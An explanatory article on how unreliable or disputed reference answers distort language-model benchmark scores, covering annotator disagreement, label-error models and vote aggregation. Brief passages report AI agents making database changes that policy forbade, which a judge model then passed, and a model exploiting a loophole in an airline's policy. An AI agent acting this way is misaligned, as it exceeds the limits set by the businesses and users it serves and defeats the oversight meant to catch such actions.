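# Unreliable reference answers in the evaluation of language models

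## What a score against a fixed answer measures

To measure how well a language model does a task, evaluators usually collect a set of inputs, write down the expected output for each in advance, run the model, and count how often its output matches. Researchers publish many of these test sets as benchmarks. Developers use benchmark scores to compare models, and buyers and governments treat them as evidence of what a model can do.

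Scoring against a fixed answer assumes that each input has one right output and that the people who wrote the test found it. This assumption causes few problems in arithmetic. But careful people give different answers when a task calls for interpretation, such as judging whether a comment is insulting or what a customer is unhappy about. The expected output for such a task records how certain people read the text under certain instructions. Some expected outputs are mistaken, and others are only one of two or three defensible answers. The score alone does not show whether the expected outputs have either problem.

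### From an item to a score

An *item* is one test case, made up of an input and an instruction. Suppose an online shop wants a model to sort its email. In one item, the input is an email from a customer who says that a parcel arrived late with its contents broken and that the support line did not help. The instruction is to name the main complaint. Five *annotators*, the people whose judgements go into the test set, read the email. Three choose lateness and two choose damage. The shop stores the majority's answer, "late delivery", as the *reference answer*, which the literature also calls a gold label, ground truth or answer key. Test sets usually leave out minority votes such as the two for damage.

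A *grader* then decides whether the model's output counts as a match. It may be a line of code that compares two strings, a person, or a second language model. If the model's output is "late delivery", the grader records 1; if it is "damaged goods", the grader records 0. The score is the average over all items:

score = (items on which the output matches the reference answer) ÷ (all items)

Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, write the same quantity as a probability, P(Ŷ_L = Ŷ_R). Ŷ_L is the model's response, and Ŷ_R is the aggregated human rating, in which a rule such as majority vote has merged several judgements into one. The formula has no term for correctness. A model that matches the stored answers on 820 of 1,000 items agrees with them 82% of the time. That figure is guaranteed to be the model's accuracy only if every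 stored answer is right and no item has another right answer.

Scoring against a fixed answer is the norm. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, while 40.7% used only exact matching. Many of the items scored this way presumably have an undisputed answer, so these figures do not show how many benchmarks have disputed ones. But among the benchmarks whose designers defined what they were measuring, 47.8% were meant to measure a contested concept, such as "harmlessness".

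Three-to-two splits among annotators are common. For the dataset in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators independently labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the data. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, describes an example from GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with emotions. Five people tagged the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and no two gave the same set of tags. The dataset's makers kept any tag with at least two votes, so the reference answer is "approval", which only two of the five had chosen. A model that answers "gratitude" is marked wrong, even though one of the five chose that tag.

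### Four cases, two of them miscounted

Whether an output matches the reference answer is a separate question from whether it is right, or at least defensible. Combining the two questions gives four cases, shown here with the parcel email.

| | Output matches the reference answer | Output does not match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Output is right or defensible** | "Late delivery". Counted as a success, properly. | "Damaged goods". Counted as a failure, though two of five annotators gave this answer. |
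| **Output is neither** | "Billing error", if someone had stored that by mistake. Counted as a success, though the email has nothing about billing. | "Billing error", with "late delivery" stored. Counted as a failure, properly. |

Scoring against a fixed answer can fail a defensible output that doesn't match the answer and pass an indefensible one that does. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found both errors in τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for agents (language models that act through software tools). In one task, a user cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent adds $402 and $306 and correctly reports $708. The benchmark fails it because the grader looks for 1628 in the reply, a total that includes flights the user had just asked to cancel. In another task, a user wants to return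 two orders. The agent hands the user over to a human without making the return, and passes because the grader finds the database unchanged and has no check for the return. Of the 112 τ²-Bench tasks that experts reviewed, the benchmark wrongly failed the agent on eight and wrongly passed it on three. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the total, so a score can be about right even when a fair number of the individual verdicts are wrong.

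An evaluator can tell from the score alone which column of this table an answer belongs in, but not which row. Determining the row requires a second judgment that does not depend on the key, and that judgment can also be disputed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how the model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers this a better solution for the user, but the airline might well disagree.

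### Wrong keys, ambiguous items and vague criteria

It is common to put every doubtful reference answer down to "label noise". That lumps together three conditions with different remedies.

A *wrong key* is an incorrect reference answer to an item that has a correct answer. The $1,628 answer is one example. Land and Bikel (2026) give another in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, from a benchmark in which the key marks the best of several replies. For a question about business etiquette in Japan, the reply marked as best claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Wrong keys persist because benchmark makers rarely revisit labels after release, and other people copy the errors when they build new benchmarks from old ones.

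An *ambiguous item* doesn't give enough information to settle on one reading. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of asking whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may answer no, taking "Cheesehead" as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may answer yes, knowing it as a slur from the Second World War. Anthropic also mentions ambiguous tasks in the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench, which required a script without specifying where to save it, although the tests assumed one particular location.

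A *vague criterion* is an instruction that leaves open where to draw the line. "Helpful" and "toxic" are the usual examples. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that people may reasonably disagree about how helpful a reply is because of its length. If a reply answers the question correctly but takes six paragraphs to do so, two annotators can agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it is helpful.

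An item with more than one defensible answer, through ambiguity or vagueness, is an *indeterminate item*. The parcel email qualifies on both counts. "Main" could mean the complaint that comes first, or the one that cost the customer most, and the email gives no clue as to which problem the customer minds more. (Annotators also differ in background and attention, so a split vote on its own does not prove that an item is indeterminate.)

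The wrong key for the flights question can be corrected, because the cost of the remaining flights doesn't depend on the annotators' opinions, and anyone who does the sum again will get $708. No similar calculation can settle the parcel email. If the shop hired 500 annotators instead of five, and 300 chose lateness and 200 chose damage, it would have a more precise estimate of the split but be no closer to a right answer. It could also rewrite the instruction so that "main" means "most expensive to put right". That may be sensible, but it creates a new item that includes the shop's decision about what "main" means.

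Anthropic recommends something close to leaving such items out, saying that a good task is one on which two domain experts, working independently, would reach the same pass or fail verdict. Land and Bikel also consider items without a stable best answer poor material for benchmarks, though possibly still useful in training. The advice seems right for coding tasks, since specifying a file path is easy. Guerdan and colleagues object that evaluators also need to test models on safety and harm, which many people regard as inherently subjective, and that removing every ambiguous question in those areas is generally not viable. A test of harm judgements that kept only the unanimous cases would leave out most of what makes the task hard.

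### Agreement is not correctness

*Reliability* is how closely repeated or independent measurements agree, and *validity* is how well a measurement captures what the evaluator wants to measure. Builders of test sets routinely report reliability, as agreement between annotators, and readers easily mistake it for validity.

Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), treat reliability as a precondition of validity. If annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the data. The parcel email is an example of the second problem, since the scheme allows one label where two are defensible. But consistent annotators can still be wrong, just as two witnesses who share a prejudice can give identical accounts and both be mistaken.

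For example, Guerdan and colleagues imagine a guideline under which annotators must label a comment derogatory if, and only if, it contains a word from a fixed list. Suppose the list includes "pig". All five annotators label "My uncle keeps a pig" derogatory and pass "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote", which contains no listed word. Agreement is 100% and the guideline allows only one label for each comment, but both labels are wrong as judgements of what is derogatory. The shop could get the same sort of unanimity on the parcel email by telling its annotators to pick whichever complaint comes first.

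Graders can also be consistent without being correct. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran agents through 2,160 customer-service episodes and had a language model judge each transcript. When the model judged the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with a stored answer, on 56.2% of episodes. We can't tell from that agreement rate alone whether the judge or the benchmark was wrong when they disagreed. However, human annotators had confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent made a database change that the company's policy forbade, and the judge wrongly passed at least ten of them.

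Validity also depends on the claim someone bases on a score. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* treats it as a property of how scores are interpreted, not of the test alone. Bean and colleagues break that interpretation into steps. A benchmark's designers pick a phenomenon, choose a task to stand in for it, score the task with a metric, and then make a claim about the phenomenon. A score of 82% on the shop's test is decent evidence that the model sorts email much as these annotators did, weaker evidence that it can work out what customers are upset about, and weaker still as evidence of "language understanding". Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered at least some evidence that their benchmark was valid.

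### The case for fixed answers

Fixed answers are popular because, once the answer key exists, scoring is quick and costs next to nothing, and anyone can rerun it and get the same verdict on the same output. Anthropic lists speed, low cost, objectivity and reproducibility among the strengths of graders written in code, and brittleness towards valid variations as a weakness. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, but acknowledges that they cannot serve every purpose. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) reject the single right answer as a gross oversimplification, but still credit it with making automated evaluation possible and speeding up model development.

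Comparability may be the best argument for scoring against a fixed answer. Every model faces the same key, and the evaluators set it before they saw any output, so nobody can change the standard afterwards to favour one model. An error in the key also takes the same point from every model that answers the item correctly. A comparison between two models can therefore remain valid despite errors that would make either score inaccurate alone, provided the errors affect both models about equally.

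The method is also sound in principle when something outside the annotators settles the answer. Kucharski recalls Francis Galton's 1907 report on a livestock competition in which hundreds of people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and we know it was accurate because the ox was weighed, at 1,198. Program tests and database checks can provide the same kind of independent check for language models, and can do it well. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark that checks what the agent actually changed and uses a model as grader only for qualities such as tone. The benchmark's verdicts matched those of human experts in 401 of 420 cases and were too strict in the other 19. The team was testing its own design, but the result suggests that much of the trouble with τ²-Bench came from how its designers wrote the checks.

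NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, praises automated scoring for its scale and consistency. It also warns that automating pushes evaluators towards measuring what is easy to score rather than what they wanted to know.

Scoring against a fixed answer can be justified even for interpretive tasks. Kucharski considers it legitimate to try to reproduce a particular expert's judgement, as long as the evaluator is open about whose judgement it is. If a shop wants its email sorted the way its own staff would sort it, the staff's answers are the right reference, and the rate of agreement with them is the measure the shop needs.

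## Why competent annotators disagree

Using the staff's own answers as the reference is a problem for the shop when the staff disagree. The two annotators who chose damage over lateness for the parcel email may have skimmed it. They may always care more about the goods than the timing, and would give the same answer next month. Or the email may be so unclear that all five annotators were close to guessing. The stored votes are three to two in every case, but the remedies differ. Checking the work catches slips, and rewriting the instruction can help with an unclear item, but a considered difference of opinion may remain after both.

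### From noise to human label variation

Dataset builders traditionally blamed disagreement on poorly defined tasks or poorly trained annotators. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued that disagreement often carries information about the item being labeled. They asked people which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, contrast dyes used in scans, with a disease in kidney patients. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect". The two labels have different official definitions, but most experts couldn't tell from the sentence which one applied. But everyone agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus.

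Much of the later evidence comes from *natural language inference*. In this task, an annotator reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). If disagreement were random error around a right answer, ratings of a pair should cluster around a single value as more annotators rate it.

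Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether competent annotators disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. They asked 50 raters to judge each pair of sentences on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". They then dropped raters whose answers correlated poorly with everyone else's, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted the rest with both a single bell curve and a mixture of curves that could have several peaks. For most pairs, the single curve did just as well. Where the two fits differed, the mixture nearly always predicted the ten ratings better, so the extra peaks were not an accident of which raters answered.

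Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels per item in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes about 3,100 inference items on which only three of the original five annotators had chosen the majority label. The new labels changed the most common answer on 25% of these items from one source dataset and 32% of those from the other, which is about 4% and 5% of the full source datasets. More labels can correct an unrepresentative panel. In one item, three of the original five annotators thought that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones thought that she might not be. More labels did not settle another item, in which someone is gliding with a huge parachute and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". The new annotators split 50 to 50 on whether that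 follows.

Plank named this *human label variation* in 2022. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for cases where annotators choose different labels for valid reasons, and "error" for labels chosen for invalid reasons. Plank (2024) also treats the two as separate problems and points to annotation errors in well-known datasets. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) go further in a review of recent research, calling it a fallacy to treat human disagreement as technical noise. None of this work shows how much of the disagreement in a particular dataset is variation and how much is error.

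### A model with a term for each cause

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, try to separate the causes with a model from survey research and psychological testing. Researchers in those fields have long treated an observed answer as a true value plus an error:

Y_ijt = μ_j + ε_ijt

Here Y_ijt is the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t, μ_j is the item's true label, which is the same for everybody, and ε_ijt is the error. Chew and colleagues split the error into three parts:

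ε_ijt = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

- β_j is the difficulty of the item, which affects everyone who labels it. An email that lists three problems without ranking them is hard for any reader.
- ρ_i is a stable tendency of the annotator, which shows up on item after item. An annotator who doesn't know the shop's product names will keep making the same kind of mistake.
- σ_ijt is a momentary slip by one annotator on one item. Someone clicks the wrong button at the end of a long shift and would not do it again tomorrow.

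Labels are categories, so nobody can literally add these terms together. Chew and colleagues apply the sum to a hidden quantity, the annotator's propensity to give the correct label, and then use an S-shaped curve Φ to turn it into a probability:

P(correct) = Φ(μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt)

The same difficulty therefore lowers some annotators' accuracy more than others'. With the usual logistic curve, an item that lowers the propensity by 2 reduces a nearly infallible annotator's accuracy from 99.5% to about 96%, and a good annotator's from 95% to about 72%.

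In this version every departure from μ_j is a mistake. The extension drops that assumption and gives each annotator a true label of their own:

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

The new term, δ_ij, is a stable difference in how annotator i reads item j. The two people who chose "damaged goods" may believe that a broken parcel is a more serious problem than a late one. If so, their answer correctly expresses their reading, and it would be wrong to count it as an error. The model keeps the other terms because someone with a firm opinion can still misclick.

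Most test sets have only one label per annotator per item, so a considered minority reading and a slip both appear as one vote against the majority. Telling them apart requires asking the same annotators about the same items again.

### Asking annotators about their own answers

Weber-Genzel and colleagues did this for their dataset, VariErr. They gave 500 inference items from ChaosNLI to four annotators (the paper's first author and master's students in computational linguistics). The annotators could choose more than one label for an item, but had to give a one-sentence reason for each. This produced 1,933 labels with reasons. After at least a month (Chew and colleagues put the gap at two months), each annotator reviewed everyone's answers, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

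Some of the answers were plainly slips. In one item, the premise is that certain people made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence there, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. One annotator marked the hypothesis as following from the premise, on the grounds that both sentences suggest "the speaker does not understand". This reason has nothing to do with either sentence. All four annotators rejected the answer, including the one who wrote it.

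Chew and colleagues used the second round to define error in two ways. An answer is an error against the consensus if it differs from the label whose reasons won the most approval. It is an error by the annotator's own standard if the annotator later rejected their own reason for it. They then compared ambiguous items with the rest. An item counted as ambiguous if at least two labels each had at least one annotator's approval. The comparison uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

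| | Error against the consensus | Rejection of one's own answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odds on ambiguous items, relative to other items | 9.05 times (95% interval 7.31 to 11.20) | 0.68 times (0.50 to 0.92) |
| Implied rate for a typical annotator, other items → ambiguous items | about 6% → 35% | about 8% → 6% |
| Spread between items (standard deviation, log-odds) | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Spread between annotators (same scale) | 0.30 | 1.19 |

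Annotators departed from the consensus far more often on ambiguous items than on other items, but withdrew their answers somewhat less often. If ambiguous items simply confused people, we would expect annotators to recognise some of their additional mistakes on a second look. Chew and colleagues conclude that annotators found their own readings of ambiguous items coherent even when the others disagreed. In the model's terms, part of what looks like item difficulty (β_j) when we assume a single true answer is better described as a difference in reading (δ_ij).

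However, the measure of ambiguity depends partly on whether annotators changed their minds. The Jesuit item counts as unambiguous because the annotator withdrew the odd answer, entailment, and nobody else accepted it. Had the annotator stood by it, the item would have had a second approved label and counted as ambiguous. Because standing by a minority answer makes an item ambiguous and withdrawing one can make it unambiguous, the measure pushes both ratios in the direction that Chew and colleagues found. They acknowledge that their measure comes from the annotations and call it a description, not a cause. A better test would measure ambiguity using ChaosNLI's 100 labels per item, which came from other people.

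Four people are too few for a good estimate of how much annotators differ, and one unusually harsh self-critic could account for much of the 1.19. The analysis also provides little evidence about momentary slips, because its two "occasions" are two ways of scoring the same annotation. Nobody labelled the items again.

Chew and colleagues also propose a diagnostic for whether a task has one shared truth or several stable readings. It models the odds that a judge approves a labeller's answer to an item, with separate terms for the labeller, the judge, the item and the labeller-judge pair. If there is one truth and some items are hard, most of the variance should lie between items. If there are several readings, most of it should lie between labellers and between pairs, because like-minded people will keep approving each other's answers.

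On VariErr, the variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for labellers. Chew and colleagues interpret this as support for several readings, but by their own criterion the result looks mixed, because items vary more than labellers and pairings combined. The largest variance, for judges, means that some judges are stricter than others, which could be true even if everyone agreed on the right label. In four of the 16 pairings, annotators judged their own work, presumably with some leniency. Chew and colleagues also note that two annotators may side with each other because they share a shortcut or had the same training. The results better support the conclusion that the disagreement has a structure that random noise would not produce.

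### When two physicians grade the same response

HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, provides far more data, but without a second review. Physicians read a model's response to a health question and decide whether it meets a written criterion, and their verdicts are used to check the benchmark's automated grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases, each of which pairs one response with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

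Borgohain and Mariathas coded each verdict as 1 for "met" or 0 for "not met" and divided up the variance. The physician accounts for 2.4% of it, so not many physicians are much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounts for 15.8%, because some criteria are easier to meet than others, but it explains only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians *disagree* about a case. Neither the physician nor the criterion explains the remaining 81.8% of the variance in verdicts.

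The model has no term for the case itself, so the leftover 81.8% includes differences in whether responses meet a criterion as well as disagreement between annotators. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the two parts. Two verdicts have a variance of 0.5 if they differ and 0 if they match, so a split rate of about 22% gives an average variance within cases of about 0.11. The leftover variance is 0.148, so roughly a quarter of it reflects differences between responses, and most of the rest is disagreement over the same response.

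The data can't show what kind of disagreement this is, because 94.1% of the cases have exactly two graders. Suppose 10% of all physicians would reject a certain response. Two random physicians would then split on it 18% of the time. If physicians were evenly divided, two of them would split half the time. A split could therefore reflect either a small minority view or an evenly divided profession, and agreement doesn't rule out either. Gruber and colleagues (2024), in *More Labels or Cases?*, found a similar limit with inference data. Their estimates worked reasonably well with few items and many labels each, but failed with many items and few labels each.

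No physician graded the same case twice, either, so we can't tell whether a grade reflects a physician's stable reading of the case or a slip. Slips could matter a great deal. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who looked again at a slide they had called atypical gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

The most useful finding is that graders disagreed more often when a conversation was missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas compared 8,526 cases in which physicians had, in a separate exercise, tagged the conversation by the kind of uncertainty it contained. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and on 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, which is practically the same (odds ratio 1.01, interval 0.82 to 1.25). Where the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing, they disagreed on 28.0%, and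 the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as with no uncertainty.

Real medical uncertainty makes no difference to how often physicians disagree, perhaps because two physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good response should admit it. But when a patient leaves out their age or what medicines they take, one physician may accept an answer that assumes the usual case, while another wants the model to ask first. The split rates for different kinds of conversation fit this explanation: they were highest (30.0%) where the test was whether the model sought more context, and lowest (19.2%) where it was whether the model hedged properly.

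Filling in the missing details seems sensible, but nobody has tested it by adding context to the same conversations and having physicians regrade them. Most of the disagreement would probably remain, since the uncertainty tags explain only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

### How much is carelessness or poor instructions?

A sceptic could argue, with good evidence, that most disagreement in ordinary datasets comes from annotators working too fast or lacking clear instructions. In *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up*, Zaghouani (2026) looks back on twenty years of making Arabic datasets and reports that disagreement about syntax usually came from unclear guidelines or mistakes. Better guidelines and more training worked reasonably well for syntax but badly for hate speech, where speakers from different countries and backgrounds often really did disagree about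 what was offensive.

Careless workers are also common enough that a dataset without checks for them deserves less trust. When Nie and colleagues recruited annotators online for ChaosNLI's main inference items, about 40% failed an entry test of five easy questions. Those who passed still faced hidden checks, and their accuracy on clear items settled at around 92%. The annotators who split 50 to 50 over the parachute had passed this screening, so inattention is not a plausible explanation for their disagreement.

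VariErr gives the most direct evidence on how much of the disagreement is error. The annotators failed to uphold 221 of their own 1,933 answers (11%), spread over 188 of the 500 items. That is a lot for trained people who had to write down their reasons, and it supports the sceptic. But most of the disagreement remained after Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed every label that none of the annotators who chose it still defended. The total number of distinct labels on each item, summed over all items, fell from 878 (an average of 1.76 per item) to 749 (1.50 per item). Self-confessed error thus accounts for about a third of the surplus over one label per item.

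The proportions change if the other annotators judge the labels. Keeping only labels with a reason that at least two of the other three annotators accepted leaves 1.28 labels per item, which removes more than 60% of the surplus. Some of the additional labels removed will be mistakes that the annotators who chose them didn't notice. Others may be sound minority readings, and the data don't show how many of each there are.

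Self-rejection is an imperfect measure of error too. In one item, the premise gives the price of a newspaper preprint as perhaps 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction and later withdrew the answer, although two of the other three thought the reasoning made sense. The annotator may have spotted a mistake or may have found the case for "neutral" more persuasive. These items were also selected for disagreement, so the proportions don't carry over to an ordinary test set.

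Another way to check for carelessness is to give people the same item twice. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, had native speakers of three Arabic dialects label 6,731 YouTube comments as sexist or not, with three annotators for each dialect. When 96 comments reappeared in later sessions, annotators repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time on average. Yet all three annotators agreed on only 65.9% of comments, or about 77% agreement between any two of them. This suggests that slips did not cause most of the disagreement, since annotators would then have contradicted themselves about as often as they contradicted each other.

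The annotators also scored at least 95% on hidden clear cases, so they understood the task. They seem to have used different thresholds. Working from the same definition, one of the three Moroccan annotators labelled 33% of comments sexist and another labelled 55%. Ninety-six comments is a small sample, and some annotators may have remembered their earlier answers, but the gap is wide. This result differs from HealthBench's, where overall strictness explained very little, so the relative importance of the model's terms evidently depends on the task.

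Poor instructions are harder to assess than carelessness, because a strict rule can lead annotators to agree on wrong labels, as the word list for derogatory comments did. Aroyo and Welty describe guidelines that told annotators to treat geographic relations as static. Under that rule, annotators should label Monica Lewinsky as "located in" the capital when a sentence says she "came here to get away from the chaos in" the capital, though on a natural reading she has left.

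Studies of why annotators disagree tend to find several causes. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which deals with toxic comments, lists misunderstood instructions and missing context that raters fill in differently among the causes. For example, a rater who imagines that a rude comment is a reply to something worse may not label it toxic. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) covers a task in which people name the unstated link between two pieces of text, such as cause or contrast. Of 300 annotations examined, 31% differed because the link was inherently ambiguous, and others differed because of missing context or the mental effort of the task.

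Annotators can also agree on an item that is ambiguous. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, found items with more than one possible reading that most annotators read the same way. In one of them, 82 of 100 annotators took technological advancement to imply advancement in electronics, although technology can advance in other ways. If five annotators were drawn from the same population, at least four would give that answer more than three-quarters of the time, and the item would seem unambiguous.

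## How several judgements become one reference answer

The shop has five votes on the parcel email, but its test set has room for only one answer. *Aggregation* is the rule that turns the votes into that answer. The shop could use one annotator's answer, count the votes, ask somebody to settle the disagreement, or estimate how reliable each annotator is and weight the votes accordingly. Each rule rests on a different assumption about whose judgement to trust, so the same votes can produce different reference answers.

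### A single annotator

Using one annotator per item is the cheapest option, and that person's judgement becomes the reference answer. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, by Passonneau and Carpenter, describes a common version. A project has two or more people label a sample, revises the instructions until they agree well enough, and then gives each remaining item to one person. Researchers have paid little attention to whether the sample represents the rest of the data. Even if the sample is representative, good agreement on it doesn't show which of the remaining labels a second annotator would have disputed.

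### Majority vote

Majority vote works well if each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong and they make their mistakes independently. Suppose an item has two possible labels and each of five annotators picks the right one with probability p. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four of the five annotators are right. If p is 0.7, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 25 such annotators, it would be right about 98% of the time.

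Some items mislead people, though. If each annotator has only a 40% chance of being right, the same formula shows that the majority is right about 32% of the time, and with 25 annotators that falls to 15%. The inference item about technological advancement and electronics may be one of these misleading items.

A real dataset probably has both kinds of item. If 80% are ordinary (p = 0.7) and 20% are misleading (p = 0.4), a majority vote of five annotators per item gives the right reference answer 73% of the time, and a vote of 25 gives it about 82% of the time. The figure would settle at 80% as panels grew larger still, because the majority would be right on every ordinary item and wrong on every misleading one.

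Annotators who share a misreading also break the assumption of independence. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, gives a formula for the accuracy of a majority vote among three voters whose errors are correlated. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time when their errors are independent, 71% when the correlation is 0.5, and 70%, no better than a single voter, when they always err together. The study's own voters came close to always erring together, with a correlation of 0.96. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, while a majority of independent voters would have been right 64.9% of the time.

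Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as an effective number of votes:

n_eff = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine language models (k = 9 voters) labelled 1,000 inference items from ChaosNLI, and Kohli counted a label as wrong if it differed from the majority label of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors (φ) was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72% of items, whereas independent voters with the same error patterns would have been right on about 94%.

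Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same kinds of item. Human panels look much better by this estimate, but the calculation uses the human majority as its reference. If most people share a misreading, the calculation treats it as the right answer and can't count it as a correlated error.

The stored answer to an indeterminate item can depend on which annotators were on the panel. If 60% of annotators would choose lateness for the parcel email and 40% damage, a majority vote by a random panel of five would store "late delivery" 68% of the time and "damaged goods" 32% of the time. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) point out in *STABLEVAL* that one-vote margins can also make rankings of AI systems unstable, because removing a single annotator may change the label.

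### Adjudication

Under *adjudication*, somebody makes a further judgement where the annotators disagree. This makes sense if the adjudicator knows more than they do, or if discussion brings out something that one of them missed. Adjudication also assumes that items on which the annotators agree don't need checking. But two annotators who are each right 80% of the time on a two-label task, and err independently, will, as Passonneau and Carpenter note, agree on the wrong label for 4% of items, which the adjudicator will never see.

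Discussion can also be hard to reproduce. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), a radiologist and two radiology residents independently graded 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. They then met to discuss every image except those where all three had clearly said yes to osteoarthritis or all three had clearly said no. They followed no fixed rule, so two images with the same three independent grades could end up with different final grades. The panel gave 23 of the 50 images a grade that means "doubtful", although the public repository they came from had labelled every image healthy or diseased.

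The choice between these two references affected the study's main result. High-school students had labelled the images with and without help from an AI classifier. When their labels were scored against the repository, the help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a significant gain. When they were scored against the panel on the 27 images it considered clear, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant. The loss of significance is partly because 27 images provide less evidence than 50, and the estimated effect shrank only moderately (the odds ratio fell from 1.23 to 1.16). Baltay and colleagues call their panel a competing reference, not a demonstrated improvement.

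### The Dawid–Skene model

Knowing which annotators to trust would help, but measuring their accuracy seems to require the right answers, which are still unknown. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the annotators' accuracy and the right answers together. They were working on patient records, where doctors' notes conflicted and nobody knew the true response.

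The model has two sets of unknowns. The first, π_k, is the share of items whose true label is k. The second, θ_jkl, is the probability that annotator j gives label l to an item whose true label is k. An annotator's θ values form a table of habits, showing for example how often that person calls a damage complaint "late delivery". If y_ij is the label that annotator j gave to item i, the likelihood of all the labels is

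L = ∏_i Σ_k π_k ∏_j θ_j,k,y_ij

For each item and each possible true label k, we multiply how common k is by each annotator's probability of giving the label they actually gave if k is the true label. Because the true label is unknown, we add up these products over every possible k. Multiplying the sums for all items gives L, and the best estimates of π and θ are the values that make L as large as possible.

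The estimation usually starts from the majority votes and alternates between two steps:

- Estimate the labels. Treat the annotators' habits as known, and calculate how probable each label is for each item.
- Estimate the annotators. Treat those probabilities as fractional counts, so that an item with an 89% chance of being "late delivery" counts as 0.89 of a late delivery. Then recalculate how common each label is and how often each annotator confuses one label with another.

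The two steps repeat until the likelihood stops improving. Dawid and Skene's abstract calls the procedure "slow but sure".

Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which the model selects a different label from the majority of annotators. Label 1 is the true label for 20% of items and label 2 for the other 80%. Two annotators choose label 1 for an item, and a third chooses label 2.

If the truth is label 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

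If the truth is label 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Dividing each figure by their sum gives label 1 a probability of 11% and label 2 a probability of 89%. Label 1 is improbable even though two annotators chose it, because it is rare and they often give it by mistake (40% and 30% of the time when the truth is label 2). The third annotator, who chose label 2, misses label 1 only 10% of the time when it is the truth.

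The model gives no weight to annotators who answer without reading, and it can still get useful information from those with a consistent bias. Passonneau and Carpenter used it to label word meanings, with up to 25 crowd workers per sentence, at less than half the cost of the conventional method. The model assigned high certainty to most labels, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed.

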